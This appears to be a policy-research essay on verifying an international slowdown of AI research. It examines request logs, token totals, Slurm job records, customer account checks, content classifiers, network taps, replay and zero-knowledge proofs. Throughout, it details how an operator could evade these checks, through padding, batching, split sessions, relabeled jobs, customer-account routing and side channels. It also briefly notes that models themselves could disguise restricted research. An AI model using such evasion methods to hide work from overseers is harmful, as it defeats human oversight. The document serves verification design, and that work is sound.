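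Research agents can be hard to tell apart from ordinary customers because so much customer traffic is software work. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025), programming rose from 11% of the tokens it handled in May 2025 to around 50% in November. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that software development made up more than a third of Claude use in Anthropic's September 2025 figures. In the same month, Anthropic found that coding was more common among customers who connect their own software to Claude than among people using its chat service. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) reports that coding tasks continued to move from chat to these automated connections.

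The percentages measure different things, and OpenRouter's customers probably write more software than the average chatbot user. None of the percentages shows how much of the software work was AI research. An inspector would need that figure to know how many research-like sessions to expect from customers alone.

A proper test would require request logs from a company's own research agents and from customers' coding agents, with both groups using the same model and agent software. The researchers would also have to train the classifier on some companies or projects and test it on others, or it might learn only one team's habits. AI companies have this data and could run the test internally, but they have little reason to publish a result that would make their research easier to monitor.

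### Topics in encrypted traffic

There is some evidence that metadata can reveal what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a Microsoft study, describes an attack by someone who can observe a chatbot's encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt it. The attacker trains a classifier to infer the topic of a prompt from the sizes of the packets carrying the answer and the time between them, without reconstructing any of the text.

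The attack is possible because chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption scrambles each piece but barely changes its size, so a long word produces a larger packet than a short one. The timing also varies with the text. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Predictable text therefore arrives in quicker bursts than unusual text. Whisper Leak uses the whole sequence of packet sizes and timings, and still works against providers that put several tokens in each packet.

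An inspector using the same method to find AI research would face much less favorable conditions. An attacker picking out one sensitive subject from general conversation can look for answers that differ in vocabulary, length and structure. AI research and ordinary programming share much of their vocabulary, and agents doing either produce a lot of Python code and short commands. Agent answers are also short, with a median of 214 tokens, so each one gives a classifier little data. Combining hundreds of answers from the same session might help, but Whisper Leak does not test whether the method can distinguish agents doing AI research from agents doing other programming.

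The operator could also remove most of the signal with almost no overhead. Chatbots send answers in pieces so that people can start reading at once, but agent software doesn't need this. If the model server sent each finished answer in a single message, an observer would learn only its total size and when it was sent. The operator could hide the size too by padding every message to the same length with meaningless data. At roughly four bytes per token, a 214-token answer takes up about 850 bytes, and 99% of answers in TraceLab would fit into 32 kilobytes.

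Padding every answer to 32 kilobytes would use nearly 40 times as much bandwidth as the median answer needs. That would not matter on an ordinary data-center network. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a strict limit of 1 megabyte a second between nodes, which would allow a node to send only about 31 padded answers a second. A verifier could use such a limit to discourage padding. Padding has a legitimate use, though, because it protects customers from eavesdroppers, and a verifier who wanted to forbid it would have to explain why customers should accept the risk.

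### Total token volume

A verifier could look at how many tokens a company's models process in total, rather than at individual sessions. A sudden rise might mean that the company had put thousands of research agents to work. To tell whether it had, the verifier would need to know how much of the total came from customers, and no AI company appears to publish how its tokens are split between internal and external use. The Institute for Progress has proposed that companies publish how they divide their computing power, which would fill part of this gap.

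Customer demand alone can grow very fast. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) finds that the token volume it tracked on OpenRouter rose 11.1-fold in the year to April 2026, a rate that doubles volume about every three and a half months. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts OpenRouter's total at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or roughly 8 trillion a day.

Suppose a company's models process 10 trillion tokens a day in March and 20 trillion a day in September. One possible explanation is that the company has released a popular coding agent. The average session in TraceLab used about 12.9 million tokens, because each request included the conversation so far. At that rate, about 780,000 sessions a day would account for the whole increase, which would take 260,000 developers starting three sessions each. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite a figure of more than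 7 million monthly users for Cursor, another coding tool.

Now suppose the company has released nothing new and has started running research agents around the clock. In TraceLab, an average request and the tool calls that followed it took 28 seconds, so an agent that never stopped would make about 3,050 requests a day. At 154,000 tokens per request, it would process about 470 million tokens a day. It would therefore take about 21,000 agents to produce the same increase of 10 trillion tokens, and more agents if they spent long periods waiting for experiments. The verifier could not tell from the total alone which had happened.

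A steady token total would not rule out automated research. If the company's chips were already fully occupied, it could make room for research agents by limiting customers' usage, and the total might hardly change.

The verifier would also have to specify which tokens to count. About 96% of the input tokens in TraceLab came from the cache, so the chips did not have to reprocess them. If the hypothetical company's new traffic followed the same pattern, the company could report the increase as 10 trillion tokens or as about 430 billion newly processed ones. Both figures would be accurate, but the company could hide a surge by switching from the first measure to the second between reports.

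Token totals would be more useful if the verifier could subtract the tokens that customers had paid for. The remainder would be an upper limit on the company's own use, which includes payroll and customer-support agents as well as research. The limit's reliability would depend on the accuracy of both the billing records and the total token count.

### What a disguise would cost

The cost of disguising research agents depends on what the operator needs them to resemble. Making them look like chat users would be expensive. An agent with a typical 120,000-token prompt would have to produce about 13,000 tokens per answer to bring its ratio of input to output down to nine to one. Those tokens would cost 33 cents at the price of $25 per million output tokens that Zhu and colleagues list for Anthropic's Opus models. The average request in TraceLab costs 11 cents, so the disguise would roughly quadruple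 the bill. The operator could instead shorten the prompts by having the model summarize the conversation more often, but each summary took an average of 156 seconds in the commercial sessions that Chang and colleagues studied.

An operator would have no reason to go to this trouble if customers were allowed to run coding agents. Its research agents could use the same software as customers' agents, and most of their requests would need no changes. The operator might still need to hide a few features, such as long gaps during experiments and steady activity at night.

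An agent can easily remove the gaps by saving its notes and ending the session when it launches a training run. A new session can read the notes when the results arrive. The log then contains two sessions of ordinary length, with no long pause in either. The new session has to process the notes, but a summary is usually much shorter than the conversation it replaces. Of the summaries that Chang and colleagues recorded, 99% shortened the prompt by more than 70%.

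The cost of delaying requests depends on how often the operator does it. In the service that Chang and colleagues studied, the cache kept a conversation for five minutes after its last use. If the next request came later, the chips had to process the whole prompt again. At the prices they used, reading 120,000 tokens from the cache costs 6 cents, and processing them again costs 75 cents. Delaying every request by more than five minutes would raise the average cost per request from 11 cents to about 80 cents and add more than four hours to a task with 50 requests. Delaying only one of those 50 requests, while an experiment was running anyway, would raise the cost of the task by about 13%. These are customers' prices, and an operator with its own data center could reduce the extra cost by keeping the cache longer on cheaper storage.

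The operator could also vary its research over the day to match customer demand. If days and nights were each 12 hours long and research fell to 17.6% of its daytime level every night, as requests did at Ant Group, the agents would do about 41% less work than at a constant daytime rate. That would slow down a company in a hurry, and the work would be lost when chips were idle and research was cheapest to run. But a company with customers around the world would need to cut its research less because its demand varies less over the day, and one that sells overnight batch processing might not need to hide its night work at all.

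Batching requests would hide the timing better. The operator could collect requests from many agents and release them together at fixed intervals, so that arrival times no longer showed how long each agent's tools had taken. With a ten-second interval, each request would wait five seconds on average, adding about four minutes to a task with 50 requests. Most research could easily tolerate that delay. A verifier might notice the unnatural regularity, but would need to know whether the operator also batched its customers' requests to save money.

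An operator could avoid nearly all of these costs by sending its research agents' requests through customer accounts. The log would then attribute those requests to paying users.

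## Checking job schedules and account records

A request log shows which account sent each request to a model, but not what an agent did between requests. If the agent ran an experiment on AI chips, the job should be recorded by the scheduler, the program that decides when each job in a data center runs and on which machines. With both logs, an inspector could trace a research agent's work as it alternates between reasoning and running experiments.

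### What a scheduler records

Many research clusters use a free scheduler called Slurm. The manual for its job records, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than 100 fields. They include the user who submitted the job, the account it ran under, its priority, the resources it requested, the machines it used, and its submission, start and end times. Slurm also stores the full command that launched the job and the folder it ran in. Some fields link related jobs. For example, variations submitted as one batch share a job number, and a restarted job keeps its old number.

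No field records what a job is for. The closest are a free-text comment and a "workload characterization key", which the user or operator can set to any string.

Schedulers record jobs, not requests. A model server might appear as a single job that runs for weeks, however many agents use it, so without the request log, the scheduler's records are of little use for telling automated research apart from ordinary inference.

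### Following an agent through two logs

In this invented example, a research agent with its own software account, agent-17, is testing a learning-rate schedule.

| Time | Log | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02–09:31 | Requests | agent-17 | 61 requests to the model |
| 09:32 | Scheduler | agent-17 | Submits job 4101: 8 chips, folder "lr-test" |
| 09:40–12:05 | Scheduler | agent-17 | Job 4101 runs |
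| 12:06–12:18 | Requests | agent-17 | 24 requests to the model |
| 12:19 | Scheduler | agent-17 | Submits job 4102: same folder and command, one setting changed |
| 12:27–14:51 | Scheduler | agent-17 | Job 4102 runs |
| 14:52–15:03 | Requests | agent-17 | 19 requests to the model |

The account name and the timing connect the two logs, with requests resuming a minute after each job ends. The second command differs from the first by one setting, which suggests the agent used the first result to plan the second experiment.

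*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks improving an image-recognition model on a shared Slurm cluster. For each experiment, the agent read its research notes, proposed one change, edited the code, submitted a job and stopped. A small program restarted it when the job finished, and the agent then kept or discarded the change. It submitted about 150 jobs. Excluding those that failed almost at once, the median run took two and a half hours. Queueing and training took about 90% of the ten weeks.

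The whole project used about 2,400 chip-hours, equivalent to fewer than one and a half chips running continuously. It would have been unusually easy to follow because the researchers allowed only one experiment at a time. A company in a hurry would probably run many at once, and the experiments' entries would be mixed in the logs.

Agents also use schedulers differently from people. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) studied 7.1 million jobs on a Harvard cluster in July 2026. People who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of users, but their agents accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of the chip-hours.

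| Behavior | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to revise and resubmit an experiment | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Jobs canceled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs that finished within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Resubmissions that left the memory request unchanged after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |

An inspector might use these differences to estimate how much of an account's work came from agents, but agents' jobs and people's jobs are too similar to classify a single job this way. The scheduler records did not show which jobs came from agents, because agents and people shared accounts, so the researchers had to check whether each command came from a known agent program, such as Claude Code. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring a separate account for every agent.

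The cluster serves scientists in many fields, and an agent refining a climate simulation could leave the same trail as one refining a neural network. To identify AI research, the inspector would have to combine the trail with other evidence, such as chip counters that show the jobs were training models.

### What the link adds, and when it disappears

Agent-17 looks like any other coding agent in the request log. The scheduler alone shows some small training jobs, which could come from a customer adapting a model to its own documents. Together, the logs show a program that repeatedly designs a training run, waits for the result and changes the next run. Most automated AI research would fit that description, but so would a bank's agent tuning a fraud detector, so the inspector would still need to know whose agent it was and what it was being used to improve.

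An inspector can't link an agent's requests to its experiments if the experiments run somewhere else. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submits Slurm jobs to four systems at three computing centers, so each center's scheduler would record only some of the jobs. If the experiments ran on undeclared chips, the inspector would see only pauses in the request log. An operator could also reserve a group of chips as one long job and run many experiments inside it, which might leave a single entry in the scheduler.

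Research that involves no training, such as comparing the answers of existing models, may leave no jobs to link.

### Attempts to classify jobs

In an early public test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released 3,430 labeled jobs from a Slurm-style cluster and asked others to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job was training. The test used chip readings rather than job records. The team's own best classifier was 93% accurate with a minute of readings from the middle of a job, but the best result with the first minute was about 83%, perhaps because loading data looks similar whatever the model. All the jobs were training runs, so the test did not cover telling training from inference or research from customer service.

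Balamurugan and Bush (2026), in *OmniPilot*, used scheduler records from about 500,000 jobs on another Harvard cluster. They wanted to predict how fast language models would run on different chips, so they looked for jobs that served such models. They could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, a common program for this. The records showed how busy the chips were and whether each job had succeeded, but not which model it ran or how many tokens it processed. They concluded that this was not enough for their purpose. For privacy reasons, they chose not to read the job scripts, which would have shown more.

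Program names help identify a job only if it runs well-known software. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) matched jobs on American research supercomputers to a list of known applications. Of the jobs that didn't match any application on the list, 80–90% were running users' own code. Research agents also write much of their own code, so many of their experiments would probably go unidentified too.

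Other studies got the missing information from other sources. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) matched 7,399 jobs to 12 university departments by looking up each user's group. Computer science had reserved only 4.9% of the chip time, but chemists and engineers may have been training AI models too. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model read a job's code and settings to identify the model and dataset the job uses. An inspector could do the same, but would then be examining the content of the work.

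No published study appears to have tried to identify AI research agents from scheduler records, with or without a request log.

### Labels that administrators can change

Some schedulers label workloads by purpose. Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for managing AI chips, sorts them into categories such as building, training and deploying models. According to NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category*, the software gives each type of workload a default category, which administrators can change. Companies have ordinary reasons to change it, since they organize their work differently. Even an accurate label might not help an inspector, because a model server for research agents would normally be the same type of workload as one for customers.

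Administrators can change Slurm's records after a job has finished. According to documentation from RPTU, a German university, they can edit a stored job's comments, characterization key and resource counts. The operator also controls the database, so a dishonest one could alter any other field.

A verifier could detect later edits by collecting a digital fingerprint of each day's records. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the records, so it would no longer match them if anyone changed an entry. Scher suggests a similar signed ledger for a company's software code. Neither method would detect a label that was false when it was first recorded.

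### How far a company's own logs would go

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that inspectors could enforce limits on AI research without any new technology. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and chip readings. They write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments and jobs. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that use the most computing power, question employees, and have AI systems search the remaining records. Choussat and Khoja think finding prohibited research this way may be "largely trivial".

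The paper does not test this proposal, but one strength of the proposal is that it does not depend on any single label. If an operator renamed agent-17's jobs "customer support", the code would still train small models with different learning-rate schedules. A convincing disguise would also need false messages, experiment notes and code changes that agreed with one another, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. That would be very difficult for a program with hundreds of researchers.

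Small, highly automated projects would be easier to hide. In a data center with 5,000 chips, a project like Safdar and Saadeldin's would use about 0.03% of the chip-hours over ten weeks, so inspectors who began with the largest jobs might never reach it. Also, few people would need to know about it. The researchers gave the agent instructions at a few points and otherwise spent an hour or two a day watching for faults.

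Relabeling jobs takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't change their size or timing. Inspectors could therefore ignore the labels and check whether bursts of requests repeatedly start just after jobs end. This pattern might connect an agent's requests to its experiments even if the operator put them under separate accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts send requests, each starting a burst about once an hour, and another 1,000 accounts run experiments. The chance that an unrelated account starts a burst in the minute after a given job ends is about 1 in 60. The chance that this happens after five jobs in a row is about 1 in 780 million, so a false match would be unlikely even among the million possible pairs of accounts.

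Random delays would weaken this evidence, and sending the research requests under a large customer's busy account would make it useless. If the account already starts several bursts a minute, one of them will follow the end of almost any experiment by chance.

### Records that the operator does not write

To find such requests, the verifier would need someone else's records of what the customer did. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reviews what cloud providers know about their customers, including names, payment details, internet addresses, and the hardware and hours on each bill. It concludes that customers can fake much of the identity information but can hardly alter the technical records behind their bills. Those records help if only the customer might cheat, but a dishonest operator could falsify the bills, so the verifier would need to compare them with records held by others.

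| Record | Held by | What it could expose | If the customer colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Company registers, tax authorities | A customer that does not exist, or that the operator secretly owns | A real, independent company passes |
| Payments | The customer's bank | Usage that nobody paid for | The operator can return the money through another deal |
| Requests and tokens | The customer | Research added to a real customer's account | The customer supplies matching figures |

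For identity checks, *Governing Through the Cloud* points to banks' enhanced checks on risky clients. These can include commissioning reports on who ultimately owns a company, which might reveal that a customer is a front for the operator.

Payment records make a false customer more expensive to maintain. At the earlier figures of 11 cents per request and 3,050 requests a day per agent, a customer running 1,000 research agents would be billed about $335,000 a day, or $122 million a year. An operator that secretly funded the customer would get this money back as revenue, minus taxes and fees, but it would have to explain how a company with no other business could afford the bill.

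The customer's own usage records are the most direct check on research hidden in a genuine account. Suppose the operator reports that a customer used 2 billion tokens on Tuesday, but the customer's records show 1.2 billion. The extra 800 million tokens would be enough to run nearly two research agents around the clock. For an operator that processes 10 trillion customer tokens a day, even a 1% discrepancy between the two sets of records could hide about 210 agents.

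Many small customers keep no such records, so an operator might spread its research over thousands of small accounts, much as criminals split a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit (known as structuring). The verifier could choose accounts at random in proportion to the tokens they use, so that splitting the work would not reduce the chance of selection. If false accounts handled 1% of all tokens, 300 selections would have a 95% chance of including at least one, though the inspectors would then have to recognize it as false.

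### When the customer cooperates

A colluding customer can pass all of these checks. It is a real company, its payments go through a real bank, and its usage records match the operator's because the research requests did pass through its account.

The verifier could still ask whether the usage makes sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The verifier could ask the same about a firm with 20 employees that bought $122 million of agent time a year and released no software. Scher suggests comparing an organization's records with outputs that inspectors can verify, such as its products.

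Collusion also increases the number of people who could report the cheating. Scher would model rewards for them on an American program that pays people who report securities violations 10–30% of the money collected, and that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher expects less from asking several employees to sign statements that no restricted research is under way, because a highly competent cheater could arrange for false statements.

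These checks are weakest when the government behind the cheating also has power over the customers, banks and company registers. Records from foreign customers and their banks would then be more trustworthy than domestic ones, but an operator could avoid running its research under foreign customers' accounts.

A start-up might use agents to do AI research on its own account and later sell the results to the AI company. Its identity, payment and usage records would all be accurate. The agreement would have to specify whether such research counts toward the AI company's limit, and inspectors would probably have to read some of the agents' work to detect it.

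## Inspecting samples of prompts and outputs

A research agent's prompts and outputs usually show what it is working on. A request from an agent testing a learning-rate schedule might contain its instructions, the training script, notes on earlier runs and the latest measurements. An agent repairing a checkout page might use the same model and tools, but an inspector who read both conversations could tell them apart. The text is weaker evidence of who the work is for, so the inspector would still need the account records.

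Reading prompts is much more invasive than checking chip readings or request logs. A random sample of traffic would expose customers' conversations and perhaps the AI company's own research ideas, which a rival would value most. Scher says that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to protect. A better learning-rate schedule, for example, might be three lines of code that an inspector could memorize. Operators would therefore want software to do most of the reading.

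Scher proposes running classifiers on the content of all inference, including prompts, tool use and outputs, and involving people only when a classifier flags something. Users, or the models themselves, could disguise restricted research as something else, much as people trick a chatbot's safety filters. The classifiers also can only cover monitored chips, and inference doesn't need many chips. Many AI companies already screen their traffic for prohibited uses, so Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything, because a company could screen 99% of its traffic honestly and route its research agents around the classifier.

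### How well companies sort their own traffic

Companies already use AI to sort conversations by task without having employees read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and finally a model removes any description that still contains private information.

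On 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study, examines how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries.

The 94% figure is for sorting model-written chats into broad topics, and those chats are probably easier to sort than real ones. Telling AI research from other programming is a finer distinction. Clio's privacy rules would also hinder an inspector. If a company ran all its research agents under a handful of accounts, Clio would discard that group because it included too few accounts. An inspector would need to turn that rule off for the company's own accounts, where there are no customers to protect.

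Sorting 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Agent sessions would cost far more because they are longer. At the price used earlier, 75 cents per 120,000 tokens, having a model read one 154,000-token session would cost about a dollar. Running the session costs around $9, so checking every session would add about 10% to the bill. Using a smaller model or reading only a sample would cost less.

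In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and assigned each to one of nine kinds of work, such as building something new, fixing something broken, operating software or analyzing data. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code. This check is useful, but it is much easier to tell whether code changed than what the code was for.

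None of the nine kinds is AI research. The learning-rate agent could appear under building, operating or analyzing, depending on the day. The study also left out sessions that other programs start and run, and a company would probably run most of its research agents that way. Anthropic warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard, so even measuring a classifier's accuracy would be hard.

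People also disagree about how to label short conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated system to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. They checked their classifiers on only 149 public conversations, according to Thoughtful Technologist's critical review, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*. The human raters' agreement on topic was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If trained inspectors disagreed as much about what counts as AI research, a company could contest almost any flag.

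The closest category to AI research is Clio's "Advanced AI/ML Applications", which made up 6.0% of Claude conversations in the breakdown that Willison lists. Anthropic's June 2026 usage report also mentions a group of Claude Code requests about "AI agent design". Judging by their names, both would include a shop adding a chatbot to its website as well as a laboratory looking for a better way to train models. Epoch AI has proposed a list of the tasks that make up AI research, similar to the lists that governments keep for occupations. A verifier could use it to label examples and train a classifier, but no company appears to have published a test of such a classifier.

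Outsiders have to take all these results on trust. *How people use ChatGPT*, a separate paper with nearly the same title as the ChatGPT study, notes that outside researchers cannot read the raw conversations or try a different classifier on them. A verifier with the same limits could not tell whether the company had left anything out.

### Recording first and reading later

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how to check that nothing is missing without giving the verifier the traffic. The operator divides its chips into units of perhaps a few hundred, and network taps cover every cable connecting a unit to the outside.

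Suppose agent-17 sends a request to a model server on Monday. As the data passes, the tap calculates a hash, a fingerprint like the one proposed for scheduler records. The tap does not interpret the data, so agent-17's request, a customer's chat and a software update all become hashes in the same stream. The hashes leave over an optical fiber that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive identical copies. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap is not sending out anything else. The verifier cannot read the traffic from the hashes, but it now has a record of Monday's traffic that the operator cannot change.

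The operator keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch of hashes contains. Storage would be manageable if most of the traffic were text. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 megabytes a second for a 72-chip node, a 5,000-chip data center would have to store about 8 terabytes a day.

On Thursday, the verifier picks some stretches at random, including the one with agent-17's request. The operator must feed the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside the data center, which contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against Monday's hashes, reruns the model on the recorded input and examines the text for forbidden uses. The results are then compared, and nothing leaves the environment unless they match. If the sample passes, the verifier learns only that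 it passed. If it fails, the verifier might receive the hashes of the suspicious data, but not the text.

Cankaya points to a precedent in nuclear arms control. A system called CIVET analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no result, so they learn nothing about the weapon's design.

A check can also end without a verdict:

| What happens | What it could mean |
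|---|---|
| The operator cannot produce traffic that matches the hash | The operator has failed the check |
| Rerunning the model gives a different output | The operator described the work falsely, or there was a technical fault |
| The computers disagree with one another | One set is faulty or someone has tampered with it |

The last two results need an investigation. They could also leak a little information, because a dishonest verifier could program its computer to disagree whenever the text contained a certain fact. Each disagreement would reveal one bit, so Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

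The operator has to commit to its traffic before it knows which parts the verifier will choose. This largely solves Scher's problem of proving coverage, at least for chips behind a tap. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater has to disguise its work well enough to evade future classifiers. A research agent running on a customer-service model is an example of what Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect, an approved model doing forbidden work.

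The design assumes that no data gets around the taps. An operator might try to send data by radio or through the power lines, and Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit such channels to less than a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. At the pace of the agents in TraceLab, one agent's new text is about 600 bits per second, so a one-kilobit-per-second channel could carry the text of about one research agent. The verifier could tolerate that if the limit held for each unit.

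Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 workshop participants mostly agreed on a minimum version, but describes technical demonstrations as still in their infancy. The participants also found that security rules requiring encrypted network traffic could conflict with the taps, and discussed workarounds. It is also an open question whether the equipment can meet Cankaya's target of less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

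### What replay proves

In replay, the sealed computers rerun the model to check that the operator has described the computation truthfully. If the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input, the verifier can be confident that the traffic is what it appears to be. Without replay, an operator could run a different model from the one it declared, or hide other data in what looks like an ordinary answer.

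The rerun has to match exactly, and rounding makes this difficult. If a chip kept only three digits of each number, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If the chip added the two 4s first and then added the 8 to 1,000, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up billions of numbers, and the order of addition can still change the total slightly. Such small differences can lead the model to choose a different word.

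The sealed computers therefore need to reproduce the order of the original additions. Cankaya says the operator would have to record the chip model, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among its chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chip processed together). Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has shown that ordinary processors can reproduce a chip's results exactly for a model with 4 billion weights, but the software used to do this was not built for speed.

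The verifier may not trust the fast chips it uses for the rerun, since someone could have tampered with them. Cankaya proposes giving these chips the input but not the operator's recorded output, so that a compromised chip can't fake a match by copying it. A small, simple computer that the verifier does trust then compares the two outputs.

A successful replay shows that this model produced this output from this input, but not why anyone asked for it. Agent-17's request would pass just as a request for a recipe would, because the agent did send it and the model did answer. Replay also cannot test whether statements in the prompt are true. If the instructions say the agent works for an outside customer, the sealed computers will reproduce the answer whether or not that customer exists. Replay ensures that the classifier examines the right text, but the classifier still has to judge the purpose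 of the request and whether the prompt's claims are true.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room, which is needed only because someone has to rerun the computation on confidential data. The operator would do extra calculations to produce a mathematical proof that a certain model gave a certain output, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or the text.

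These proofs still take a lot of computation. The most efficient example that Cankaya cites, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The same chip would normally process those tokens in about half a second, so the proof took well over 1,000 times as long.

Random sampling reduces the computation needed, since only some requests have to be proved. With each proof taking 803 seconds, 100 chips could produce about 10,800 a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that the operator had misdescribed no more than 0.03% of its requests. But agents' requests are much longer. If the time grows in proportion to the prompt's length, proving a request with 154,000 tokens would take nearly 17 hours, and the same 100 chips could produce only about 140 proofs a day. Proofs for larger models would take even longer.

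Most of these systems also require the operator to publish the model's design, such as its number of layers, which AI companies often keep secret. The systems work with whole numbers, so they can't reproduce a chip's rounding exactly without simulating it, which nobody has yet done efficiently. Like replay, even a perfect proof wouldn't show what the computation was for. To learn anything about purpose, the verifier would need a second proof that an agreed classifier had examined the same text and found nothing forbidden.

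### How many samples an inspector needs

Suppose 1% of sessions break the agreement and the classifier recognizes 80% of those. Each randomly sampled session then has a 0.8% chance of being a violation that the classifier recognizes. A sample of 500 sessions would contain four of these on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.992<sup>500</sup>, or about 1.8%. The inspector therefore has about a 98% chance of finding at least one.

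Suppose the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of permitted sessions. About 495 of the 500 samples would be permitted, so about five flags would be false. The inspector would have about nine flags and could not tell from the classifier which four were genuine.

When cheating is rarer, the inspector needs more samples, and false hits soon outnumber true ones:

| Share of sessions that are illicit | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a true hit | True hits expected | False hits expected |
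|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3,700 | 3 | 37 |
| 0.01% | 37,000 | 3 | 370 |

The number of samples needed is the same whether the data center handles a million sessions or a billion. At a dollar per session, reading 3,700 sessions would cost very little compared with the chips. But people would have to sort through the false hits, which would be difficult.

The verifier can spread the samples over time. If it takes 50 samples a day and 1% of sessions are illicit, the chance that it correctly flags no illicit session is 67% on any one day, but only about 1 in 170,000 over 30 days. Cankaya argues that this favors the verifier, because an operator that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time.

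A verifier's chance of finding research sessions depends heavily on how it samples. Suppose a company processes 10 trillion tokens a day. Research agents account for 1%, and the rest is split evenly between customers' coding agents and chat. If agent sessions are the size of those in TraceLab and chat sessions the size of those in WildChat, research would make up about 7,800 of more than 1.5 billion sessions, or roughly one in 200,000. An inspector who picked 500 sessions at random would almost certainly miss it. If the inspector picked sessions in proportion to the tokens they used, about five of the 500 would be research sessions.

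Sampling by volume also suits agents because their prompts grow during a session, so the inspector could see most of what an agent has done from one late request.

The calculation's weak point is the 80% detection rate, which is an assumption because nobody has published a rate for AI research. It also treats each illicit session as an independent chance to catch the operator, who would probably use the same disguise every time. If the classifier recognized that disguise in 1% of sessions, 500 samples would have about a 5% chance of producing a true hit. More samples help much less against an operator with a reliable disguise than against one that is occasionally careless.

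### Permitted work that resembles forbidden research

Even at a rate of 1%, false positives would not be spread evenly. If 6% of permitted sessions involve machine learning, as in Clio's figures, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in six of those sessions and made no other mistakes would have a 1% false-positive rate. The same banks, universities and start-ups would repeatedly come under suspicion, and some might move to a provider outside the agreement.

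The inspector could reduce these errors by asking a narrower question, such as whether a session is for developing language models. Training a fraud detector and testing a new way to train language models both involve training, but the code, data and measurements differ, so a classifier that sees the whole session should often be able to tell them apart. A customer developing its own language model would be harder to judge, because its sessions might look exactly like the AI company's.

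Safety research is even harder to classify. A team studying how models learn to cheat on tests might train a small model with reinforcement learning, change the reward and measure the results. A team trying to raise test scores would do much the same. The code could be identical, and the only difference might be a sentence in the instructions, which the operator can word however it likes. If pacing moved staff into safety work, as the Institute for Progress envisages, there would be more of these sessions just as inspections began.

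Scher suggests that organizations register their research plans with the verifier in advance. An inspector could then compare a flagged session with the plan. This would clear up many honest cases and make it harder for a company to claim later that a forbidden project was a misunderstanding. It would not settle every case because, as Scher acknowledges, the results of research are hard to predict.

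### Research split into innocuous pieces

An operator could also divide a project so that each session looks like ordinary programming rather than research. For example, one agent could write code to load data, another could speed up a matrix calculation, and a third could plot curves.

Looking at many conversations together can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single one. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio exposed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines. But those accounts were all doing similar work, so their conversations were easy to group. The sessions in a research project would differ from one another and might be grouped with customers' work. An inspector would do better to follow the links between sessions, for example by asking for every session that used the same files as a doubtful one. The operator lists what the traffic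 contains and could leave out a link, but any files that came from outside the unit would still have crossed the tap.

Splitting the work would slow research down, because each new session has to be given background, and agents may make more mistakes when they can't see the whole problem. No one has published measurements of how large the slowdown would be.

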